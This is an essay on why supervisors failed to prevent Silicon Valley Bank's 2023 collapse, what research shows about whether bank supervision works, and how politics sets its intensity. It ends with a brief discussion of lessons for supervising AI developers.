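Supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. The San Francisco staff, two offices in Washington and California's state regulator all had to review it. Supervisors also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include.

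In October the bank, which had expected higher rates to raise its interest income, told supervisors that this income would fall. In November supervisors issued their first finding on interest-rate risk, calling the bank's model unreliable. Examiners had noticed deficiencies in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but mentioned them only in advice or conversation.

On 1 December the team sent senior officials a memorandum on how the bank would cope with a recession. Customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of the money they kept with the group. If withdrawals continued, the bank might have to sell bonds at a heavy loss. Something close to this happened three months later. Yet according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, officials at a January meeting noted that the liquidity rating could go up or down, depending on withdrawals. They planned to lower the rating for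 market risk. On 14 February, staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that the bank was a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds, lost $1.8 billion after tax, and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Its depositors, a close network of start-ups and investors, took this as a sign that the bank might fail. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. During 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it now struggled to raise emergency cash. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, which is also the date on the released draft of the memorandum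 of understanding.

The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

### Three kinds of failure

Supervisors did not recognise the interest-rate risk until late 2022. Tarullo, drawing on the OIG's work, reports that the bank's large holdings of Treasuries reassured them, because such bonds do not default. They seem not to have considered how little the bonds would sell for if the bank had to sell them after rates rose. Banking Exchange notes that the Federal Reserve also never reviewed the bank's interest-rate risk in depth, despite warnings about rising rates.

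Supervisors recognised the bank's liquidity problem but did not escalate it. They made six findings about it in 2021, the bank failed a stress test in July 2022, and an accurate memorandum followed in December. When the bank collapsed, it still had a satisfactory liquidity rating and had only partly repaired its emergency funding plan.

Supervisors also examined the process of managing risk when they should have examined the risk. The November 2022 finding concerned the reliability of the bank's interest-rate model. An equally useful question was how much the bank had already lost. The list of open findings shows a similar emphasis. The bank had 31 when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

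| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 |
| Board, risk-management programme and internal audit | 3 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 |
| Money-laundering and sanctions controls | 2 |
| Trust services | 1 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |

A count of supervisors' findings shows where the bank's managers had to spend their time, but not how seriously supervisors took each finding, because a weak password system and a possible run each count as one.

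### The dispute over causes

Almost everyone blames the bank first. In his cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review, Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". People disagree about why supervisors did not prevent the failure.

#### Weaker rules

In 2018, Congress raised the size at which banks face stricter standards, and the Federal Reserve relaxed its own rules in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Reserve estimates that under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The bank would also have had to deduct another $1.9 billion of bond losses from its capital, and large-bank supervision would have started at least three years sooner.

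The capital figure matters less than the liquidity shortfall. The bank's reported equity was about $18 billion higher than its equity at market prices, so the old rules would also have left out most of the losses. No ordinary buffer could have covered the withdrawal of 85% of deposits in two days, but a shortfall in December would have required the bank to act while it still had time.

In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023), Newell objects that supervisors did not enforce the rules they had. He testified to Congress on his own behalf, though he is a fellow of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The stress-test shortfall of July 2022 supports his claim. American Action Forum, a think tank, points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises. These help explain when the bank failed, but every other bank faced the same rates.

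The delay in large-bank supervision is the most convincing argument against the rules, because the new team found basic problems within months that the old one had missed for years.

#### A less assertive culture

Supervisory staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that, after 2018, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, but dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not support it.

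No written policy required this caution, so the evidence is mostly what staff remembered after the bank's public collapse. The bankregblog post *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous". The conclusions also placed much of the blame on Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles.

The OIG did not blame the culture under Quarles. Davis Polk (2023), a law firm, argues that if the OIG is right, weakening banks' procedural protections because of this failure would be a mistake. By Davis Polk's account, however, the OIG partly blamed the rules, because they reduced supervision while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets.

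The culture may well have slowed supervisors down, but it does not easily explain why they overlooked the bonds. Bolder examiners might have pressed harder on technology and board oversight and still missed them.

#### Waiting for consensus

The San Francisco staff could change the bank's ratings themselves, but in practice they sought agreement from staff in Washington. The Washington staff also graded San Francisco's work each year, which gave the San Francisco staff a reason to defer to them. Any enforcement action against a bank of this size also needed Washington's approval.

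This explanation fits the memorandum of understanding best, since supervisors had agreed by August 2022 that one was needed. It overlaps with the cultural explanation, because both predict that staff will keep collecting evidence. But Barr had taken over by the time supervisors were drafting the memorandum, and the delays continued. The Federal Reserve also acknowledged that earlier reviews of its supervision had found many similar problems. Both facts suggest that the slowness did not begin or end with one official's policy.

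Consensus has benefits, such as preventing one examiner from punishing a bank unfairly. Those benefits were small at Silicon Valley Bank because the people involved broadly agreed that it was badly run.

#### Governance paperwork

Newell thinks supervisors were "plenty assertive", but about the wrong things. He quotes a 2009 report by the New York Fed that urged supervisors to study banks' actual risks more and their control systems less. If he is right, tougher supervision of the same kind would have produced more findings about procedure, and the bank might still have collapsed.

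Tarullo, who has much less sympathy for banks' complaints, also concludes that supervisors looked almost entirely at how the bank managed liquidity risk and hardly at its worsening position. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) traced the failure to rapid growth, concentrated deposits and long-dated bonds. It recommended that large-bank supervisors be given guidance to look at relevant financial indicators as well as future risks.

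The governance findings that Newell criticises were correct. Directors did not hold managers accountable, and managers' pay depended on short-term profits. Some findings about process were also relevant. In November 2021, examiners criticised how the bank grouped its deposits, and the bank would have learned something vital by studying which depositors might leave together. Newell's argument is stronger as a criticism of how supervisors chose their priorities than as a criticism of governance findings in general.

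These explanations are compatible because they account for different mistakes. The late start of large-bank supervision and the attention to process help explain why supervisors missed the interest-rate risk. Consensus-seeking, perhaps made worse by the culture after 2018, explains why they were slow to act on liquidity.

### Signature and First Republic

Signature Bank had also grown quickly on large uninsured deposits, and many of its customers were in cryptocurrency. The FDIC was slow to escalate its concerns there too, so the Federal Reserve's own procedures probably don't fully explain the delay at Silicon Valley Bank.

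First Republic's uninsured deposits and exposure to interest rates were above average but well below Silicon Valley Bank's. First Republic failed more than a month later, after depositors saw what had happened elsewhere and withdrew their money. Tarullo thinks there is a case that it would otherwise have survived. Supervisors could have improved its defences, but mistakes at the other two banks probably did it the most harm.

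### What one case can show

Everyone who wrote about Silicon Valley Bank already knew that it had failed. Supervisors' decision to wait six months before downgrading it looks indefensible now, but it might have seemed fair in November 2021 to a team that had just arrived. Hindsight distorts our view of other decisions less. In July 2022, for example, the bank failed a test that the law required it to pass, and supervisors knew that at the time.

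The public record is also incomplete. Tarullo notes that nobody published transcripts or notes of the supervisors' discussions, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an examiner raised the right worry and a superior dismissed it. Newell complains that the Federal Reserve chose which documents to release. The review appeared just seven weeks after the failure and, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains, does not cover events after 8 March. The FDIC did not release comparable letters for the other two banks.

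In one assessment made before the bank failed, staff in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks in 2022 "Strong" and praised the ability of the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. The OIG later found, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed Watchdog Faults Central Bank Officials on Oversight of SVB* (2023), that the earlier regional approach "did not evolve with SVB's growth". The Washington staff had evidently seen little of this problem when they gave the rating.

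Successful supervision leaves no comparable record, because nobody publishes a report when an examiner persuades a bank to sell risky bonds in time. A single failure also cannot show how often tougher action would hurt a healthy bank. The Federal Reserve warned in its review that tougher oversight could burden banks and hinder lending. Still, Tarullo notes that three of the country's 25 largest banks failed within weeks of one another. He takes this as a sign that supervision may not reliably correct serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules.

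### Relying on governance findings

The examiners who assessed governance judged the bank more accurately than those who graded its finances. Governance was the parent company's only unsatisfactory grade, while capital kept the top grade. A supervisor who ignored governance would have had even less warning.

Examiners could have written "the risk-management programme is not effective" about a bank with bad loans or poor computer security, so the phrase did not direct anyone to the bonds. Once supervisors decided that the bank could not measure its own risks, they needed to measure the largest ones themselves. For interest rates, this would have taken an afternoon. A two-percentage-point rise in rates reduces the value of $100 billion of bonds with a duration of 6.2 years by about $12 billion, and the bank had only $15 billion of reported equity. A supervisor of AI developers would often have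 no such formula, so it would need to follow a finding of poor governance with direct tests of the company's models and safeguards.

Supervisors also let the bank keep taking the same risks while it repaired the controls that were supposed to contain them. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought the May 2022 findings could have justified an enforcement action with temporary protections, such as limits on risk or an independent review. In 2022 one of the bank's directors told supervisors that controls always lag growth. If that is true, supervisors should have limited the bank's growth until its controls caught up.

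## Whether supervision makes banks safer

To find out whether supervision usually makes banks safer, researchers have to compare many banks, including ones that survived. People usually judge supervision by its disasters. According to *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2019), leading economists polled by the University of Chicago's business school ranked flawed regulation and supervision first among the causes of the 2008 crisis. That poll, like the record on Silicon Valley Bank, covers only a failure, and it doesn't separate the effect of supervision from that of the rules.

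### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing closely supervised banks with lightly supervised ones would probably make supervision look harmful, because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses Federal Reserve time records to study this. A 2019 version reports that banks rated 3 to 5 received two to three times as many supervisory hours as highly rated ones. Suppose supervisors watch 100 troubled banks closely and 100 healthy banks lightly, and eight of the troubled banks fail but only one of the healthy ones does. The comparison would show closely supervised banks failing eight times as often, even if supervisors had saved a dozen other troubled banks.

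Estimates can also overstate the benefit of supervision. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a conference discussion, Manela (2018) points out that a bad economy could make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time. The added risk would then look like a result of the reduced supervision.

Following the same banks over time does not fully solve the problem. Delis and colleagues found that banks became less risky after public enforcement actions, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. The actions may well have worked, but supervisors take them when a bank is in bad shape, and some of those banks would have improved anyway.

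Researchers therefore look for something that changed how much supervision a bank received for reasons unrelated to its risk.

### Two field supervisors for almost 500 lenders

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies the 1983 relocation of a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home mortgages. The office covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and it moved from Little Rock to Dallas mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts was considered the most one supervisor should handle.

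Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the five states with those in the rest of the country, from the end of 1981 to the middle of 1985. Congress had recently let thrifts put more money into commercial property and construction, which were riskier than mortgages and unfamiliar to most of their managers. The rules did not change when the supervisors left, but thrifts in the five states then moved an extra 3.5% to 5% of their assets into these investments on average, and over 7% by the end of 1985. They also grew 15% to 21% faster than other thrifts.

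Excluding accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, the unsupervised thrifts' capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts. Those items caused their reported capital ratios to rise slightly, so anyone who read only the reported ratios would have thought that these thrifts were becoming safer.

In 1986 the other regional offices agreed to send 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the additional risk-taking stopped. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse in supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the thrifts' deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

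Two comparisons suggest that the Texas oil and property boom does not explain the shift toward risk. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, did not make the same shift. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. This makes the case unusually good evidence that supervision restrains risk. The estimate of extra failures is less certain, because it assumes that risky assets led to failure as often in these five states as elsewhere.

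The case also shows only what happens when supervision almost disappears at thinly capitalised lenders that have just gained new freedoms. It provides little evidence about whether adding one examiner to a team of nine makes a bank safer.

### More hours for the biggest local banks

Hirtle and colleagues come closer to answering whether supervision makes banks safer. Using data from 1991 to 2014, they matched the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with two others of similar size and business that ranked lower in their own districts. The twelve districts still have the boundaries drawn after the 1913 law that created them, although the banks within them have changed a great deal. A bank that is the fourth largest in one district might be only the eleventh largest in another. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, which received roughly twice as many supervisory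 hours as similar banks elsewhere.

The banks that got more supervisory attention had a share of troubled loans about 25% lower, and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The study estimates that 20% more supervisory time protected a bank from default as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital.

Most of the difference appeared when the whole industry was doing badly. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020) concludes that researchers should judge supervision over a complete economic cycle. A study of only the good years might have found that the extra hours were largely wasted.

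The matched sample left out the very largest banks because they had no lower-ranked equivalent to compare them with. The largest bank in the sample that received extra attention had just under $100 billion of assets. Failures were too rare to analyse. Being a big local bank may also bring other advantages, such as first choice of the most reliable borrowers. Hirtle and colleagues took account of market share but could not rule out such advantages.

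Hirtle and colleagues cite other studies that also suggest supervision makes banks safer. Rezende and Wu found that more frequent compulsory examinations were associated with higher profits and lower loan losses, and two studies found that banks became riskier and less profitable after nearby supervisory offices closed. Many researchers in this field, including Hirtle and colleagues, work for the agencies that supervise banks, because those agencies hold the confidential data. This does not prove bias, but outsiders cannot easily check the results.

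### Strict and lenient supervisors

The number of hours supervisors spend on a bank does not measure how strict they are. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) compared state and federal examiners, who take turns examining many smaller state-chartered banks on a set schedule. Because the schedule does not depend on the banks' condition, differences in condition should not distort the comparison. The two groups still gave persistently different ratings. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks put off correcting problems until the stricter examiners arrived.

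Agarwal and colleagues found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient they were. This seems to conflict with what happened after the move from Little Rock, but both findings could be right. The number of examiners matters a great deal when it falls almost to zero, while their attitude may matter more at ordinary staffing levels. The main weakness of the comparison is that a difference between two ratings doesn't show which was correct.

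After the 2008 crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient supervisor that oversaw about a tenth of US deposit-taking institutions, and other agencies took over its work. Granja and Leuz found that although the new supervisors were stricter, the banks transferred to them increased their small-business lending by roughly 10% on average.

That is surprising, since other studies find that banks lend less after a downgrade. The increase was concentrated in banks with plenty of capital, especially those that changed their management practices. Strict supervisors may have made these banks fix poor lending methods, which let them lend more confidently. But the increase in lending doesn't show that the banks became safer. It also came during a recovery from a housing crash, when mortgage lenders had reasons unrelated to supervision to look for other business.

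Strictness also varies over time. Using confidential supervisory records, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Bank Supervision as Information Production* that examiners become "more conservative following periods of stress and more permissive during expansion" (quoted in Tarullo). It is hard to tell whether examiners are being lenient or accurate in a boom, because most banks really are healthier then. But if examiners do relax, they do so while banks are making the loans that will go bad in the next recession.

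### Why large failures get through

Tarullo concludes from this research that supervision has made the banking system safer overall. But supervisors could prevent hundreds of small losses, miss an enormous one, and still do well in a study of averages. Tarullo thinks supervisors will miss large problems again, even when their agency's leaders want tough supervision, and he looks for the reasons inside the agencies.

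#### Forbearance

The economist Edward Kane studied the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when supervisors left insolvent thrifts open while their losses grew. Kane argued that closing a thrift would have exposed the supervisors' own failure and hurt their chances of a well-paid job later. If they waited, the thrift might recover, or at least fail after they had left. Meanwhile, its owners had nothing more to lose, so they could gamble with insured deposits.

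Tarullo finds Kane's theory incomplete. Kane accepted that Congress had pressed supervisors to keep thrifts open, and that supervisors may have recognised the danger too late. The theory also treats an agency's leaders and its examiners as one group. Leaders know their terms will end, but many examiners intend to stay and could not have overruled a decision to wait.

Kane's theory also does not easily explain why examiners would be lax with a bank that looks healthy. An inspector general must now review any bank failure that costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, so examiners who feared for their reputations should be stricter with a healthy-looking bank.

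Supervisors can also delay acting without selfish motives. Among thrifts that failed, those in the district that lost its supervisors had about three times the odds of being below the minimum capital requirement a year before closure. There may have been too few supervisors to deal with them sooner.

#### Scarce expertise

The combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. Over the same period, the number of OCC examiners grew by about 27%. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022, but the Fed has recently made plans to cut it.

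The work has also become harder. An examiner who can tell whether a bank checked a borrower's income may not be able to judge whether a set of derivatives will protect the bank from a rise in interest rates. Tarullo knows of some outstanding supervisors who have given up much higher pay, but he doubts that the average supervisor assigned to a large bank can spot a hidden risk that the rules fail to contain. The FDIC's review of Signature Bank partly supports him. The agency had struggled to fill its team there, and the staff it had lacked experience suited to such a fast-changing bank.

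#### Mistakes that nobody notices

Workers may notice if a lax workplace inspector lets a machine run without a guard, but a flaw that a bank examiner overlooks in a risk model may do no visible harm until a shock years later. The examiner's superiors hear complaints only about excessive strictness, because a bank will object to an unreasonable demand but has no reason to report that an examiner missed something.

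Senior officials can read confidential files, but they cannot repeat all the conversations and analysis behind a judgment. Tarullo says that examiners who disagreed with an instruction have occasionally weakened or ignored it while reporting that they had carried it out.

#### The checklist

Leaders of supervisory agencies tell examiners what to look at. They may have good reasons, since they can see trends across many banks. But they add each new priority to the earlier ones, and working through the list gradually becomes the examiner's job.

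Suppose an examiner notices an unfamiliar danger that is not on the list. Investigating it takes time away from the listed items, and superiors may blame the examiner if one of those goes wrong. They may also dismiss the concern, and if the bank's managers hear of that, they may start ignoring the examiner. An examiner who completes the list has a partial defence even if the unlisted danger later causes the bank to fail.

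Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of a failure outweighs these pressures. They generally told him that a failure is unlikely and far away, while the consequences of departing from their leaders' priorities are immediate. For example, if a bank has a 1% chance of failing each year and its examiner will move on in two years, the chance that it fails before the examiner leaves is about 2%, while the examiner's next appraisal is certain.

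Leaders who want rigorous supervision can therefore make it worse by adding priorities. The same pressure can produce needless findings, because examiners want to show they have dealt with every item. This would explain how banks can reasonably complain of petty demands from the same supervisors who miss a serious risk. Tarullo admits that his questioning was unscientific, so this account is plausible but not established.

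### Reforms

Tarullo rejects relying on stricter rules alone, partly because lending might move to less regulated firms. Another proposal would tie examiners' bonuses to the market price of their bank's shares and debt. But investors cannot price a danger that nobody has found, and a bank often fails long after an examiner has left. Publishing more supervisory findings would not reveal what supervisors had overlooked, and it might lead them to put less in writing.

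Tarullo sees more promise in a programme that the Federal Reserve created after 2008 for the largest banks (now eight). Its committees bring supervisors together with economists and market specialists, and let them raise tentative concerns before making a formal case, so they risk less personally if they are wrong. But the programme needs many of the best staff, so extending it to thousands of banks would be unrealistic, and some participants say it has become rigid.

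#### AI as a supervisor's tool

In the long term, he would prefer that the agencies build their own AI model. It would read financial data, confidential examination reports, banks' communications and outside commentary, and flag anything that looked dangerous. Examiners would have to investigate each flag and record their conclusion, and their superiors would then record whether they approved, changed or rejected it. At first the flags would supplement ordinary examinations rather than replace them, and a flag would not count as evidence against the bank.

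This could help with expertise, and with the checklist, because a model can raise an unwelcome subject without risking a career. The written record may be more valuable. A Federal Reserve model had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, and apparently nobody followed it up. A rule that someone must answer every flag might have fixed that, which a better model would not have done.

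The model's flags could also lengthen examiners' checklists. If it produced 200 flags a month, examiners would have even less time to pursue their own concerns. The agencies could test for this by running a model on old files and counting how many healthy banks it flagged. But recent training text would reveal which banks had failed, so a fair test would have to hide the banks' identities or use a model trained only on earlier material.

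Tarullo calls the idea speculative and says that it would not come quickly or easily.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Little Rock case is probably the most relevant to AI because frontier developers are also growing fast and gaining new abilities, and no examiners visit them. Safety scores could mislead as the capital ratios did. If the law required developers to publish these scores and nobody checked the work behind them, the scores could improve while the models became more dangerous.

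The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI developers. Hirtle and colleagues had almost 3,000 quarterly observations of closely supervised banks and still could not study failures. An AI supervisor would watch perhaps five companies and care most about events that may never have happened before. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and supervision halves that chance. If the companies' risks are independent, the chance of no disaster in ten years is 36% without supervision and 61% with it. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the supervisor was effective.

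A supervisor could learn more from smaller faults. For example, it could choose at random which of a developer's test runs to inspect closely beforehand, then compare how often safeguards failed in the inspected and uninspected runs. That would give it hundreds of cases instead of five, though inspections that prevent small faults might not prevent catastrophic ones.

The temptation to relax supervision in good times would probably carry over to AI too. If several years passed without a serious accident, delaying a release would look harder to justify, even if the models had become more dangerous.

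Overseeing only a few companies would ease some of the organisational problems. Senior officials could follow five developers much more closely than thousands of banks. An agency could also cover the whole industry with something like the Federal Reserve's committees, if it could find the people.

#### The expertise gap

Governments may find it difficult to hire qualified AI evaluators. If Thomas is right about what AI engineers earn, an evaluator on an ordinary government salary would give up most of their potential income. Higher pay would narrow the gap but not close it. People outside a bank can study how even complicated derivatives work, but much of what is known about an unreleased AI model exists only inside the company that trained it. An expert who left the industry two years ago may not understand current methods.

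The supervisor would therefore need people who had recently worked at a developer, despite the risk of regulatory capture. It could limit that risk by also hiring specialists in security, biology and accident investigation, who can judge much of the evidence without having trained a frontier model.

AI tools could help such a team search incident logs and models' written reasoning. But the most capable tools come from the companies under supervision, and a developer's own model might share the weaknesses of the system it was checking. The agency could also use a competitor's model to check the same material, provided the agency ran that model on its own computers so that neither company could see the other's secrets.

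## Political control over the intensity of supervision

The leaders of a supervisory agency decide how many examiners it employs, what the examiners look at and how much evidence examiners need before criticising a bank. Those leaders are political appointees, and in good years nearly everyone they hear from wants them to be lenient.

### Why good years favour leniency

Most regulation has supporters as well as opponents, but Tarullo points out that strict bank supervision has hardly any supporters while the economy is doing well. People who live downwind of a factory want a limit on its smoke, even if the owners resist it. Households and businesses, by contrast, want loans now and don't worry much about a possible crisis some years away. A few academics, campaigners and members of Congress do care, but they can't see what examiners are doing.

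In January 2006, the federal banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property. Banks and many members of Congress objected, and at a hearing that September both Republicans and Democrats complained that it would harm economic growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Nobody can say how many of them firmer supervision would have saved, but the agencies had identified the right danger.

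People who usually favour strict regulation can also press for leniency. When the agencies recently proposed higher capital requirements for mortgages with small down payments, community groups objected that poorer families would get fewer loans. The harm to those families would have been immediate, while nobody could name the people who would benefit from a safer bank. Timothy Long, the OCC's chief bank examiner, said after the 2008 crisis that telling people to stop lending during a boom "is hard to do".

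Tarullo argues that even if voters prefer lax supervision, they are furious when banks fail, especially if the government then rescues them. He compares this with interest rates, which most people want low until prices start rising. Politicians have largely accepted that the Federal Reserve should set interest rates independently, but they have never given independent bank supervision the same support.

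### The swings since 2008

| Period | Direction | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | Tighter | New liquidity rules and stress tests; joint committees at the Federal Reserve to supervise the largest banks |
| 2018–2021 | Looser | Higher size thresholds for the strictest standards; relaxed Federal Reserve rules; formal statements that guidance does not bind banks |
| 2023–2024 | Tighter | FDIC instructions to consider escalating old findings; a proposal in July 2023 for higher capital requirements, which the agencies never adopted |
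| Since 2025 | Looser | A higher bar for findings, fewer supervisory staff and easier ratings |

Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve during the first relaxation, wanted examiners to work more openly and predictably. According to American Affairs, he acknowledged that this might make them less effective but thought a liberal democracy should accept that. He had support from people who believed that the Obama administration had used supervision to discourage banks from serving certain customers.

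These swings don't explain every failure. Tarullo notes that the mistakes in supervising the three banks that failed in 2023 continued for years, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties.

### The changes since 2025

Michelle Bowman became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025. That October, her officials issued a statement of supervisory operating principles, an internal memorandum on how examiners should work. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

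Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, revised the memorandum in April. They warned staff not to assume that past practices should continue, and gave them detailed instructions:

- **Findings.** Examiners could issue an MRA on safety grounds only if a weakness had significantly harmed the bank's finances or, left alone, would create "a significant probability of significant harm". Enforcement action over an unsafe practice required an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, meaning substantially more than significant.
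- **Repairs.** If a competent internal auditor had confirmed a repair, examiners should normally rely on the auditor's work and close the finding. They should not wait to see whether the repair lasted, but could issue a new finding if it failed.
- **Problems the bank finds itself.** If a bank discovered a weakness and promptly began a reasonable repair, examiners would normally record only an observation.
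- **Horizontal reviews.** Examiners of large banks needed a senior official's approval to compare several banks, as they had under the Federal Reserve's original statement.

Regulators also stopped examiners from criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer or business would damage a bank's public standing. The FDIC and the OCC made this change in a rule published on 10 April 2026, and all three agencies removed the term from their joint guidance, according to Traders Union's *U.S. banking agencies remove reputation risk references from interagency guidance*. The new rating system for large banks and the narrower definition of unsafe practices, described earlier, are part of the same programme.

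The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) revised the principles again on 24 September. On 6 October, Bowman announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision, which had been divided along the boundaries of the twelve Reserve Bank districts. Examiners would stay where they were and keep their current banks. She planned to start interviewing for the new posts in early 2027. She also promised to propose raising the size thresholds for stricter rules in line with inflation and economic growth, and updating them every five years.

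#### The reformers' case

Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, said that supervisors should prioritize the problems that cause banks to fail. She had earlier denied that the Federal Reserve was narrowing its focus, saying it was "sharpening it", according to Reg Report's *New sharpened focus for Fed examiners released* (2025). Her best example is Silicon Valley Bank, because only one of its many open findings concerned interest-rate risk.

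Reformers also think that examiners waste time and treat banks unfairly. A bank that hears only that its risk management is weak may not know what to change. Guynn and Williams therefore told examiners to write findings so that a typical bank employee could understand the problem and what would properly fix it. If examiners stop repeating tests that competent auditors have already done, they have more time to look for new dangers.

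Bowman also complains that nobody is clearly responsible. Officials in Washington set policy, the regional Reserve Banks carry it out, and committees decide much of what happens in between. In her October speech, quoted in The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, she called the committees "a source for plausible deniability". An outside review she commissioned had found that examiners were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank. With one leader accountable for each region, it should be easier to see who failed to act.

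#### The critics' case

Tarullo calls the focus on material financial risk "badly misguided" because a bank's financial figures can depend on its processes, such as how it checks its risk models. Outsiders cannot tell whether examiners who pay less attention to process also check fewer of these models. Barr, who voted against the new ratings for large banks, argues that closer supervision has made banks safer without reducing their profits.

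Critics also dislike how the changes were made. Tarullo describes a kind of "stealth deregulation", in which an agency's leaders leave the rules in place but tell staff to enforce them less strictly, and the public has no chance to comment. *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, makes a similar point without disapproving. It notes that the April changes could take effect immediately, outside the process for making regulations, and that on balance they favoured banks.

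Leaders can also tighten supervision quietly, but banks notice and complain. The April principles made complaining easier by encouraging banks to report examiners who violated the principles. They created no similar channel for anyone who thought an examiner had been too lenient.

#### Where they agree

Both sides think examiners at Silicon Valley Bank paid too much attention to process and acted too slowly. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes issue findings on minor points or expect every bank to copy whichever method they consider best, so he would support some limits on horizontal reviews. He also sees some value in naming the officials who must decide whether to escalate a concern and giving them a deadline. This is close to Bowman's argument about accountability.

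The April principles would probably have helped examiners with Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. One of Guynn and Williams's two examples of clearly significant harm was a loss big enough to leave a bank less than well capitalised, even if the loss appeared only at market prices. By that test, examiners could easily have justified a finding at the end of 2022, when the bank was insolvent at market prices.

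But the governance findings of May 2022, which were more accurate than the bank's financial grades, would have been harder to justify, because examiners would have needed plausible evidence that a passive board was likely to cause significant financial harm. Guynn and Williams also told examiners not to make banks place assets with the Federal Reserve in advance as a condition of later borrowing, although Silicon Valley Bank had struggled to raise emergency cash. Looking directly at losses is an improvement, but the higher standard of proof seems likely to slow the examiners whom Bowman wants to act faster, especially when there are fewer of them.

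### Independence after the Supreme Court decisions

Congress gave bank supervisors some protection from political pressure. The agencies do not depend on Congress for a yearly budget, and the law was meant to stop presidents from dismissing most of their leaders without good cause. The Comptroller of the Currency never had that protection from dismissal, but the law forbids the Treasury secretary to intervene in particular cases before the OCC.

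On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed much of this protection. In Trump v. Slaughter, it ruled six to three that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning a 1935 precedent. The same day, in Trump v. Cook, it voted five to four to preserve protection for Federal Reserve governors, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Tarullo expects the Slaughter ruling to cover the FDIC, which, like the trade commission, writes rules, judges cases and enforces the law.

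The Federal Reserve's exception rests on the tradition of independent monetary policy. Lisa Cook won on the narrow ground that the administration had dismissed her without letting her answer the accusations against her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). In a footnote that Tarullo quotes, Chief Justice John Roberts seemed to accept the Federal Reserve's existing enforcement powers, but he did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Congress therefore probably couldn't make an AI supervisor independent by placing it inside the Federal Reserve.

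The White House had gained considerable control even before these rulings. In February 2025, the president ordered independent agencies, including the Federal Reserve in its regulatory work, to submit to White House oversight. Tarullo notes that the president's appointees did not appear to resist. Five months later, Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience at the Federal Reserve that he intended the Treasury "to drive financial regulatory policy".

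#### Less deference to agencies

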